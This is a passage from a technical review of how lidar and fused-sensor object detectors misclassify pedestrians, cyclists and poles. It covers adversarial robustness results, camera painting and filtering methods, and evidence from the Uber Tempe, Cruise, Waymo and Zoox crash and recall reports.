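The safety-critical classes lost a larger share of their AP than cars did in 18 of the 20 combinations of detector and attack, and both exceptions involved PointPillars. On the safety-critical classes, the two voxel detectors lost more than the two pillar detectors, both on average and in the worst case. Voxel detectors were especially sensitive to small shifts in point positions, and pillar detectors to extra points.

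Newer designs were not consistently safer. FocalFormer3D had a much higher mAP than CenterPoint on unaltered scans (70.5 against 58.0), but its score on the safety-critical classes fell just as much when the scans were altered. PointPillars' small losses are less reassuring because its mAP started at only 35.9. PillarNeSt started high, at 66.9, and had moderate losses.

The attacks caused missed objects far more often than false alarms. Objects near the car were still vulnerable to attacks that shifted point positions, even though they have many more returns than distant ones. The one attack that did not rely on knowledge of the detector's internal workings had little effect, with losses below 3% on nuScenes.

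Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that detectors memorise typical shapes and point densities from their training data. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments do not test it directly. They also do not show how often such errors occur in traffic, because rain, dirt and ordinary sensor noise do not alter the point cloud in ways chosen to make a detector fail.

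## What changes when cameras or earlier scans are added

Adding camera images or earlier scans to a lidar detector can help test why it failed. If it labels poles as people because lidar records no colour, adding camera images should remove most of these errors. If it misses people because a single scan shows no motion, adding earlier scans should help it find anyone who is walking. Neither test isolates a single cause, because camera images add resolution as well as colour, and earlier scans add points as well as motion.

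### Attaching image labels to lidar points

*PointPainting* (Vora, Lang and colleagues, 2019) shows a nuScenes scene with a pedestrian and a pole, both 25 m from the car. The two are easy to tell apart in the camera image but look almost identical in the point cloud.

Their method, which they call painting, has three steps:

1. An image network gives every pixel a score for each class. For KITTI, the classes are car, pedestrian, cyclist and background.
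2. The program calculates where each lidar point appears in the image and attaches that pixel's scores to the point.
3. An ordinary lidar detector processes the extended points.

A point on a pedestrian might have a score of 0.9 for "pedestrian", and a point on a pole might have a score of 0.95 for "background". PointPillars needs almost no changes, since each point just has 13 values instead of nine.

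Vora and colleagues "painted" the input of three lidar detectors by adding class scores from camera images to each lidar point. The table gives the change in bird's-eye-view AP on the KITTI validation set, in percentage points.

| Detector | Pedestrian, easy | Pedestrian, moderate | Pedestrian, hard | Cyclist, easy | Cyclist, moderate | Cyclist, hard | Car, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
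| PointPillars | +5.3 | +4.6 | +5.1 | −4.0 | +2.8 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| VoxelNet | +3.1 | +2.6 | +2.3 | +2.0 | +2.3 | +6.6 | +0.2 |
| PointRCNN | +4.3 | +2.6 | +3.4 | +1.7 | +6.1 | +7.1 | +1.5 |

Detection improved much more for pedestrians and cyclists than for cars. On nuScenes, painting raised the AP of an improved PointPillars from 64.0 to 73.3 for pedestrians and from 14.0 to 24.1 for bicycles.

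In one KITTI scene, painting stopped PointPillars from confusing a pole with a pedestrian, but Vora and colleagues do not count how often this happened. Their pedestrian gains are about as large for fully visible people as for partly hidden ones, which is indirect evidence that painting mainly removed false alarms. Fei and colleagues also added image labels to PointPillars and tested on the same validation set, but their pedestrian gain in 3D AP rose from 2.0 points at the easy level to 4.1 at the hard level. This suggests that the camera also helped find hidden people. In the pictures described earlier, their fused detector corrected both the false pedestrians and the missed people.

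The gains are less certain on KITTI's test set. Fei and colleagues' detector scored only 0.3 points higher than PointPillars in 3D AP for pedestrians at the moderate difficulty level, and 0.6 points lower at the easy level. Painted PointRCNN had larger gains of 3.8 points for pedestrians and 4.3 for cyclists in bird's-eye-view AP.

These improvements do not show that colour was the missing information. Traffic cones gained more than any other nuScenes class, almost 17 points, and Vora and colleagues attribute this to how few lidar points a cone produces. A camera covers the same cone with many pixels, so resolution may matter as much as colour. The image networks were also trained on additional labelled data, including 100,000 images for the nuScenes version, so a painted detector benefits from many examples of people that the lidar-only detector never had.

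Errors in the image labels limit the gains. When Vora and colleagues took the labels from the annotators' boxes instead of the image network, mAP on nuScenes rose by 27 points. This increase overstates the value of perfect recognition, because the annotators' boxes also show where each object ends.

Wrong image labels can make a detector confuse pedestrians with cyclists. In one KITTI scene, the image network labelled pedestrians standing close to parked bicycles as riders. A rule then treated any bicycle within 1 m of a rider as part of a cyclist, so the program painted all the parked bicycles as cyclists too. The detector reported two cyclists who did not exist. Vora and colleagues do not explain the four-point loss for easy cyclists with PointPillars, but the same rule may have contributed to it.

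### Using camera detections to reject lidar boxes

Peri and colleagues used a simpler method. They ran a lidar detector and a camera detector separately, then deleted every lidar box that had no camera detection within a set distance. This uses lidar for position and the camera for recognition.

The filter is a more specific test than painting because it cannot add a box, move one or change its class, so any rise in AP must come from removing false alarms. Bicycle AP rose by 8.3 points, and by slightly more (from 53.2 to 62.3) when Peri and colleagues ignored false alarms on objects of other labelled classes. Most of the deleted false bicycles were therefore on things that nuScenes does not label, rather than on pedestrians, cones or barriers. This is good evidence that background objects caused many of the false bicycles and that a camera can identify them.

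Adult AP barely changed, perhaps because the filter also deleted real people. A count of the deleted boxes of each kind would settle this.

The filter also does little at long range. In *FOMO-3D*, Yang, Tu and colleagues applied it to motorway recordings, using a front camera and scoring objects up to 230 m away. AP changed from 58.4 to 58.3 for people and from 74.8 to 75.0 for cyclists. Yang and colleagues explain that image-based distance estimates become less accurate far away, so a camera detection may no longer lie near the lidar box for the same person.

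### Finding objects with either sensor

The *FOMO-3D* detector can add boxes as well as remove them. One branch proposes boxes from lidar. Another takes objects that OWLv2, a general-purpose image model, finds in the camera images and places them in 3D using lidar data and another model's distance estimates. A final stage compares all the proposals with the lidar and camera data and determines their position and class.

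In the nuScenes scene described earlier, the fused detector found the adult and the construction worker the lidar-only detector missed, and it rejected the false bicycle. The table compares AP on the whole validation set for Peri and colleagues' lidar-only CenterPoint, the same detector with their camera filter, and *FOMO-3D*.

| Class | Lidar only | With camera filter | *FOMO-3D* |
|---|---|---|---|
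| Adult | 86.9 | 86.6 | 90.7 |
| Child | 0.1 | 5.3 | 29.8 |
| Construction worker | 25.3 | 35.8 | 60.2 |
| Bicycle | 50.2 | 58.5 | 72.8 |
| Stroller | 8.7 | 31.6 | 40.1 |

The score for children improves the most relative to its starting point. It rises to 59.2 when "child" boxes on other kinds of pedestrian no longer count as false alarms, so much of the remaining loss comes from those boxes. Labeling another pedestrian as a child matters less for safety than missing a child.

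The motorway data help distinguish two ways a camera can improve detection. Yang and colleagues first gave camera data only to the final stage, so the detector could re-examine objects that lidar had already proposed. They then added object proposals from the camera.

| Version | Person | Cyclist | Traffic cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 58.4 | 74.8 | 82.6 |
| Camera data in the final stage | 65.4 | 77.7 | 86.0 |
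| Camera proposals as well | 68.7 | 79.3 | 88.9 |

About two thirds of the gain in detecting people came from re-examining lidar proposals, and one third from proposals generated from the image. So many of the people were already among the lidar proposals, but with the wrong class, a low confidence or an inaccurate box. Yang and colleagues report that the lidar-only detector confused cones with people on the motorway, and they attribute this to the similar cylindrical shapes of cones and people.

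The choice of image detector mattered mainly for rare classes. Replacing OWLv2 with a detector trained only on driving data left mAP at about 80 for the most common nuScenes classes, including adults, but lowered it from 27.6 to 12.2 for the rarest, including children. Cameras thus help with unusual road users largely because image models can learn from huge collections of pictures, while no comparable collections exist for lidar.

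*FOMO-3D* also makes errors caused by the camera. In one scene, OWLv2 drew many duplicate boxes around construction workers. The fused detector gave the boxes the correct size in 3D but kept some of the duplicates. An image does not determine how far away an object is, so several 3D boxes along the same line of sight can cover the same pixels. Each box then picks up image features that match a construction worker, even if only one contains a person.

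The design is also far too slow for driving. On the researchers' hardware, the distance model takes 1.59 seconds per image and OWLv2 takes 0.83 seconds per crop. With six cameras and two crops per image, processing one set of camera images takes almost 20 seconds if the models run one after another. Yang and colleagues recommend the detector for labelling recorded data and suggest training smaller models to imitate it.

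### Deciding which sensor to rely on

Fusion helps only if the detector gives more weight to the sensor with the better information. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* tries to improve this weighting with a map of sensor reliability. Cao and colleagues divided the area around the car into cells and trained a model to predict the share of objects in each cell that the camera and lidar detectors would each find. The model uses only the cell's distance, its direction and the local density of lidar points, which are available before the car detects any objects.

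A small added layer then scores each sensor in each cell:

score = evidence from the sensor's features + λ × log(predicted reliability)

The detector converts the camera and lidar scores into weights that add up to one. It learns a parameter, λ, that controls how strongly the map of predicted reliability affects these weights. For example, if the features favour neither sensor, λ is 1, and the predicted reliability is 0.6 for the camera and 0.3 for lidar, the camera gets a weight of 0.67 and lidar gets 0.33.

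Cao and colleagues added the map to four existing fusion detectors and tested them on nuScenes. It raised mAP by 1.3 points for TransFusion, 1.1 for BEVFusion, 0.4 for FUTR3D and 0.1 for GAFusion, though the GAFusion gain was not statistically significant. For BEVFusion, the same extra training without the map raised mAP by 0.3 points, and a map of random values lowered it by 0.2, so the map's content helps slightly.

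The gains are small partly because some detectors already adjust the weights themselves. GAFusion, which has the most adaptive fusion of the four, gained the least. The map also gives a truck and a pedestrian in the same cell the same reliability, although cameras and lidar differ in how well they detect each. Cao and colleagues built the map only from missed objects, so it does not reflect which sensor produces more false alarms. They report only averages across classes for the fusion test, so the effect on pedestrians and bicycles is unknown.

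Choosing between sensors also cannot recover an object that neither has measured. In their test of separate detectors, 37% of pedestrians were missed by both, so a perfect choice between the two outputs would have found only 63%. If the two detectors' misses had been independent, the share missed by both would have been about 29%. The excess suggests that some misses have shared causes. For example, a van can hide a person from both sensors, and a distant person has few pixels as well as few lidar returns.

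Fusion before the final decision can still help when both sensors provide only weak evidence. Suppose 5% of candidate locations contain a person, and the evidence from either sensor alone raises the probability to 20%. A detector with a 30% threshold would miss the person with only one sensor. If the evidence from the two sensors is independent, combining it raises the probability to 54%. Fusion doesn't help if a van completely hides the person from both sensors.

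### What earlier scans add

Caesar and colleagues introduced the practice of combining several lidar sweeps in their nuScenes baseline, and it is now standard on that dataset. The program first corrects the older points for the car's own movement. As the car moves, the beams hit new parts of a stationary object and fill some of the gaps between rows of points. A walking person leaves a trail of points, while a pole's points stay in one place.

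Two scans are usually too few to show that a person is walking. *Drosophila-Inspired 3D Moving Object Detection Based on Point Clouds* (2020) points out that, with ten scans a second, someone walking at 5 km/h moves only about 0.1 m between scans. The error in the nuScenes car's estimated position can be as large as that, though it probably changes little from one scan to the next. Half a second of scans makes the movement much easier to detect.

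Combining more scans does not improve detection of every object. *VADet* (2024) varied the number of combined scans on Waymo data. Detection of stationary vehicles kept improving up to 16 scans, the largest number tested, while slower-moving vehicles did best with seven. The average over all vehicles barely showed this trade-off, because about 80% of them were stationary. The comparison did not include pedestrians, but a person moving at 1.5 m/s covers more than 2 m over 16 scans, several times their body width.

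*Semantic-Supervised Spatial-Temporal Fusion for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that its method for combining scans raised SECOND's AP on nuScenes from 79.9 to 84.4 for pedestrians and from 25.2 to 28.3 for bicycles. PointPillars improved by only 1.4 and 1.9 points, respectively. The method also adds training on the class of each location, so the gains can't be attributed only to motion or extra lidar points.

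Scanners that measure velocity directly allow a better test, because they add motion without adding points. In *AevaScenes*, researchers from the scanner's manufacturer and Carnegie Mellon University trained the same detectors with and without this measurement. For moving pedestrians more than 200 m away, TransFusion's AP from a single scan rose from 0 to 42 with velocity. Objects at that distance have about 15 points on average, which give little information about shape, so motion can determine whether the detector finds a person.

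Velocity still helped when the detectors had five scans, raising AP for pedestrians, including stationary ones, from 13 to 33. Collecting one scan with velocity takes a tenth of a second, while collecting five scans takes half a second, during which a car at 60 mph travels about 13 m.

The scanner measures only movement towards or away from itself. A pedestrian walking straight across the road at 1.5 m/s, 25 m ahead and 2 m to one side of the scanner, has a measured speed of only 0.12 m/s. This measurement is therefore least informative for a person crossing directly in front of the car. Earlier scans complement it because they show sideways movement.

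*AevaScenes* labels poles and tree trunks as a class. Comparing confusion matrices for detectors with and without velocity data would directly test whether that data stops detectors from mistaking poles and trunks for people.

### Does reliance on motion explain missed people who stand still?

Kuznietsov and colleagues found that lidar detectors miss standing people more often than moving ones, which may be because the detectors have learned to treat a trail of points as a sign of a person. The training data makes this plausible. *SOAP* (2024) found that 67% to 79% of vehicles in four driving datasets were stationary at some point, while the share was markedly smaller for pedestrians. Poles are always stationary, so a detector trained on combined sweeps may learn to treat a narrow, upright object that never moves as background.

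But camera detectors that process single images, and so cannot use motion, show a similar pattern. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that all the camera detectors it tested missed people with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride. People with their legs together are often standing at crossings or traffic lights. Posture itself therefore seems to affect detection, perhaps because separated legs make a person easier to recognise.

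Reliance on motion is probably one of several reasons lidar detectors fail. The *AevaScenes* benchmark scores moving and stationary objects separately, so it could be used to test whether adding velocity data makes a detector worse at finding people who are standing still.

### How tracking smooths labels and fills gaps

A tracking program links boxes from successive scans that seem to belong to the same object, so it can combine their labels instead of relying on the latest one. If a detector labels a cyclist correctly in 80% of scans and as a pedestrian in the rest, and the errors are independent, the most frequent label over five scans is correct 94% of the time. A stable label also helps the car predict the object's path, and changing labels contributed to the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

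Smoothing fails when the same error recurs. A cyclist riding straight towards the car looks much the same in every scan, so a detector that labels them a pedestrian once will probably do so again. Schäfer and colleagues' roadside tracker combined measurements over time and still classified such a cyclist as a pedestrian. Likewise, if a detector labels a pole as a pedestrian in every scan, the result is a steady track of a person standing still.

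Tracking can also keep an object in the car's picture of its surroundings when the detector briefly loses it. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show how much this depends on the assumed pattern of misses. In their KITTI example, a tracker is 99.9% certain that a distant black car exists, and then the detector misses it in three scans in a row. If the tracker assumes that the detector misses a real object 5% of the time, independently in each scan, the probability that the car still exists becomes

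(0.05³ × 0.999) / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) = 0.11

The tracker would probably drop a car that is still there. Motro and Ghosh instead let each object switch between a detectable and an undetectable state, so one miss makes another more likely. The probability after three misses is then 0.875. The change improved tracking with all three detectors they tested, but only for vehicles.

The same reasoning should apply to a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van. Tracking cannot help with someone the detector has never found, such as a person who first appears from behind the van, because the tracker has no object to keep.

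### Misalignment, delay and darkness

Image labels help only if they are assigned to the right lidar points. A camera that points 1° away from its assumed direction shifts the labels by 44 cm at 25 m. If a pole stands half a metre from a pedestrian, this shift could put most of the person's labels on the pole. Even with correct alignment, the outlines from an image network are imprecise. In one KITTI scene, "pedestrian" labels also covered points on the wall behind a group of people, though the painted PointPillars put no boxes there.

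Timing causes smaller shifts. The nuScenes cameras take 12 images a second and the lidar completes 20 sweeps, so some sweeps have no matching image. Vora and colleagues tested labels from the previous image, so that the lidar detector would not have to wait for the image network. Over a twelfth of a second, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves about 12 cm and a cyclist riding at 5 m/s about 42 cm. The mAP stayed at 33.9, though an average over ten classes could hide a small loss for cyclists. The whole painting step added less than a millisecond of delay.

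Darkness affects cameras much more than lidar, and its effect on a fused detector depends on how the detector combines the two. Peri and colleagues' filter removes a lidar box on a pedestrian if the camera detector misses the person at night. Cao and colleagues' reliability map has no input for light or weather, so it assigns the camera the same reliability at noon and at midnight, and only the learned image features can correct the weights. Night scenes make up about 12% of nuScenes, so a serious drop in performance in the dark would not show clearly in the overall score.

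A detector that accepts proposals from either lidar or camera, like *FOMO-3D*, can still find a pedestrian by lidar when the camera image is dark, but it has to reject false alarms from both sensors.

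## Crash and recall records from vehicles on the road

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car combined lidar, radar and camera data, and its software recorded how it classified her and what path it predicted for her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used these recordings to reconstruct the crash. A record like this can also show how a wrong label affects the way a car drives, whereas benchmarks evaluate only the detector's boxes.

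### The Tempe crash

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a modified Volvo with one roof-mounted lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was travelling at about 45 mph on a dry road with street lighting. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

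The software combined the sensor data to sort objects into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other", its class for unknown objects. The class affected the path it predicted:

- It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane.
- It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- It assumed no destination for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a path from the person's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

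The software also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded them whenever it changed the object's class. The table shows how it classified the woman. The distances are estimates from the recorded speeds, rounded to 5 m.

| Time before impact | Distance | Class | Sensor | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | vehicle | radar | none |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | other | lidar | stationary |
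| 4.2 s | 80 m | vehicle | lidar | stationary |
| 3.9 s | 75 m | vehicle | lidar | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 75 to 50 m | switches between vehicle and other | lidar | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | bicycle | lidar | stationary |
| 2.5 s | 50 m | bicycle | lidar | along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | other | lidar | stationary, partly in the car's path |
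| 1.2 s | 20 m | bicycle | lidar | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software detected the woman early and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian. The classification it kept longest lasted for the final 1.2 seconds before the crash. The classification "bicycle" was partly right, since she was pushing one, but it led the software to predict she would move along the road instead of across it.

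NTSB's explanation is that she was crossing away from a crosswalk and that Uber had not designed the system to consider jaywalking pedestrians. This better explains the incorrect predicted path than the incorrect classification, because NTSB also says the software could classify people as pedestrians away from crosswalks.

Too few lidar returns may explain some of the early labels. A 64-beam scanner like KITTI's would get about 27 returns from a cyclist seen from the side at 80 m, and about 70 at 50 m, according to the formula for expected returns. NTSB does not give the number of beams on Uber's lidar. If Uber's lidar was similar, the software had little shape information while it was switching between "vehicle" and "other". But the software switched back to "other" at about 30 m, where such a scanner would get almost 200 returns, so sparse data can't be the whole explanation.

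The cameras probably contributed little to the early labels. In the recording from the system's forward camera, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. The NTSB attributes the first label to radar and all the later ones to lidar. But the software had rules for prioritizing one sensor's track over another's, so the table doesn't show how a lidar-only detector would have classified her.

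Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version classified the woman correctly when she was about 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It also predicted that she would cross the car's path, and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

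This suggests that the sensors had collected enough information to recognise her. It is weak evidence of how well the new software would recognise other people pushing bicycles, because Uber ran the test itself and had revised the software after the crash.

### Prediction, braking and supervision

The wrong classes would have mattered less if the software had kept the woman's earlier positions. It had more than four seconds of measurements of something crossing the road before it detected an emergency. After the crash, Uber changed the software to use all of an object's earlier positions, even when its class changes.

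The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when its plan to steer around the woman no longer worked. By then, preventing the collision required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of change to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted braking, longer than the time left.

In any such emergency, the software also suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. NTSB reports that Uber added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

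The software was designed to brake hard after the delay only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the speed of the impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, from six seconds to about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or make the crash less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

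The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the classification error. In its findings, the NTSB treats the software's failure to classify the woman and predict her path as a limitation whose risk Uber should have managed. This makes sense for a test vehicle, because its developers expect errors and rely on other safeguards to prevent crashes.

One such safeguard, Volvo's own emergency braking system, was already in the car. It could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated the crash with its system active, varying the woman's movement in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and slowed to less than 10 mph before hitting her in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked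 ideally, so these results are probably optimistic.

### A utility pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo robotaxi without passengers hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. No one was hurt. Waymo recalled the software and map in all 672 of its vehicles capable of driverless operation. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

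1. The pole, or a similar permanent object, stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface on which the car could drive.
2. The perception system gave the object a "low damage score".
3. The object was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much damage a collision with the object would cause. If so, the software detected something at the pole's position but treated it as harmless, as it might treat a plastic bag or a small plant.

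The recall therefore involves a perception fault, but it may not be one that researchers report for lidar detectors. Waymo does not say that the software mistook the pole for a person or failed to detect it. If the software had labeled the pole a pedestrian, the car would probably have avoided it. Most tests of box detectors would not reveal this fault, because poles are not a scored class and missing one does not lower a detector's score.

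Waymo entered "not reported" under the cause of the defect. It fixed the problem with software that responds better to poles and a map that includes the missing road edges. The map change could prevent the same collision even if the perception system gave the pole the same score again.

Uber's records include a similar collision before the Tempe crash, in which a test car hit a bent bollard that leaned out of a bicycle lane into the car's lane. The NTSB does not report whether the software had detected the bollard, so this case can't be counted as a perception fault.

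### People lying next to the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane against a "Do Not Walk" signal and stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

Cruise (2024) submitted a technical analysis of the crash to the California Public Utilities Commission. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, wrote it. The public version omits many details as confidential business information. The table gives the main events, with times relative to the Cruise car's first contact with the pedestrian.

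| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian. The Cruise software is still tracking her correctly. |
| −1.9 s | By about this time, classification and tracking have become intermittent. |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. The car is 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her. |
| −0.3 s | The software classifies her correctly for the last time. |
| −0.25 s | The software starts to brake and steer because it detects occupied space ahead. |
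| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. The software wrongly identifies a side impact. |
| +1.8 s | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then starts to pull over. |
| +8.8 s | The car comes to its final stop. |

The most serious perception fault was an error in the pedestrian's position. Just before the impact, the car's lidars could detect only her raised leg, because most of her body was out of their view. The software's last track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore treated the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision.

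A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible throughout to a left-side camera on the car. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

The loss of the pedestrian label did not cause the dragging. Exponent explains that after a collision, the software responded the same way to all objects except motor vehicles and other large objects. The emergency braking did not depend on the label either, because the car braked for occupied space. This crash is therefore better evidence about tracking and blocked sensors than about confusion between classes.

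Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses the same material to argue that the car could have braked much sooner. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility. It then lost track of the pedestrian, whom the Nissan had just struck a few feet away. Koopman argues that after this the car should not have moved again without approval from remote staff.

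Exponent concludes that the Cruise car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that braking could have prevented contact if the software had requested it at least 0.78 seconds before. She landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before contact, which left no time to recognise her there, but the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before she landed. Koopman's argument is therefore convincing if the software could have treated the first collision as a warning.

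Exponent also thinks that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, but that an attentive one would not have driven on afterwards.

A less serious case occurred in San Francisco on 8 May 2025. An e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a vehicle moving at less than 0.5 m/s, or about to start, could stop detecting a person lying in certain places next to it. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

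Zoox does not name a sensor or explain why its software lost the person. It corrected the fault with new software alone, so it did not need another sensor to cover a blind spot. The new software might recognise returns that the old version ignored, or it might keep tracking a person who is no longer in view. These changes would correct very different faults, and the filing does not distinguish between them.

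Published benchmarks provide little evidence about people lying this close to a car. Kuznietsov and colleagues report results for people sitting or lying down, but not separately for those right beside the vehicle. The public nuScenes dataset doesn't include data from the lidars that covered the cars' blind spots.

### When a recall does not separate detection from response

Waymo's recall over gates and chains involves more collisions but is less informative about perception. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), identified seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. No one was injured.

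Waymo attributes the collisions to the way its software detected the barriers or the way it responded to them, but doesn't say which. A lidar could plausibly miss a chain, because the rows of a 64-beam scanner like KITTI's are 6 cm apart at 10 m, and a thin, taut chain could hang between two of them. But the software could also have detected the chain and determined that it was safe to continue. The filing doesn't provide enough information to count any of the 16 collisions as a missed detection.

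For comparison, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in how its cars responded to a hazard they had detected. On faster roads, a car could detect a lane that might be too flooded to drive through, but slow down without stopping. Better detection alone would not have corrected this.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a detection fault that did not involve a person or pole. In June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene that was not blocked off by traffic cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. A remote operator then guided it back out. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. No one was hurt, and Zoox found no similar events in its records.

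Smoke can scatter laser light and hide objects from cameras, so either lidar or cameras could have contributed. Zoox names no sensor in the filing and leaves the cause field empty, so it would be wrong to cite this recall as a lidar failure.

### Why crashes and recalls do not give error rates

To calculate how often a perception system mislabels pedestrians, researchers need to know how many errors it made and how many pedestrians it encountered. Crash records include only the errors that contributed to a crash. Uber's test cars had driven the 11-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The NTSB's timeline covers a few seconds of one trip and does not show how many other people the software had misclassified without the car hitting them.

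The San Francisco crash was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise filed together with Exponent's analysis. One injury is too few to estimate the rate precisely. By a standard calculation for rare events, it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million miles. Only some of those injuries would involve a perception fault.

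The number of vehicles in a recall is the number that could have made the error, not how many did or how often. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles after one collision with a pole because all of them used the same software and map. Likewise, Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after one incident with an e-scooter rider.

The amount of detail also depends on who writes the record. NTSB had access to Uber's data and published a timeline in tenths of a second. Manufacturers write their own recall reports, and a short description of the defect may identify the affected software without explaining the fault. This makes companies hard to compare, because a company that explains its perception faults can appear to have more of them than one that omits the cause.

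### Why false alarms rarely appear

If a car brakes for a pole that its detector has labelled as a pedestrian, there is usually no collision to investigate. A test vehicle in Seoul stopped suddenly when its detector mistook roadside bushes for vehicles, and the incident became public through a research paper. If another car had hit it from behind, the crash record might have described only a rear-end collision.

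Uber's earlier records could hide such errors. Its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report why the test cars had slowed or stopped. Some may have braked for objects that weren't there, but they could also have been waiting at red lights.

A recall for unnecessary braking is not necessarily evidence that a false alarm caused it. CarComplaintData's *Recall 25E019000* (2025) reproduces a summary of a Zoox recall for unexpected hard braking, for example when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind. Both riders were real, so the software may have detected them correctly and then predicted their paths badly or reacted too strongly.

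Measures that developers take against false alarms can also contribute to a crash. Uber's one-second delay in emergency braking was such a measure, and it was active in the Tempe crash, where the hazard was real. Uber removed the delay after the crash and told NTSB that false alarms had not increased as a result, but by then it was testing its cars at no more than 25 mph.

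## What detector errors mean for driving safety

A self-driving car's planning software forecasts where each detected object will be over the next few seconds and changes the car's speed or path if they would otherwise collide. A detection error matters for safety when it changes the speed or path the software chooses, so an error that is harmless on one street can be fatal on another.

### How each error changes the car's response

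If the detector misses a person, the system does not predict that person's movement, and the car keeps its speed unless another part of the system reports an obstacle. A badly placed box can have the same effect, so *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups misses with errors in distance or speed that make a dangerous situation look safe. For example, a box 1.5 m to the side of a pedestrian counts as a correct detection under the 2 m rule, but the planner may treat a pedestrian in the car's lane as being outside it.

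Even a brief miss can cause a crash if the software handles it badly. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car following another on a highway. When the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, the car behind crashed in 27.3% of runs. These crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late. The researchers inserted the misses deliberately, so the result does not measure how often misses occur.

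A pedestrian labelled as a cyclist still has a box, but the forecast of their movement may be wrong. Suppose a pedestrian 40 m ahead is 2 m from the car's path and walking towards that path at 1.5 m/s. A planner that forecasts the crossing can brake at once. If the planner instead forecasts that cyclists will continue along the lane, as Uber's software did before the Tempe crash, it may react only when the person enters the car's path 1.3 seconds later. At 50 km/h, the car is then 21 m away, slightly too close to stop.

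If a detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, the car may underestimate how far the cyclist will travel. In two seconds, a cyclist riding at 5 m/s covers 10 m, while a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3 m. The error is smaller if the planner uses the measured speed instead of a typical speed for the class. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) ask in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* how much the wrong label matters if the car brakes for the supposed pedestrian anyway. They find no simple answer, because a wrong class can also lead to an unsafe response.

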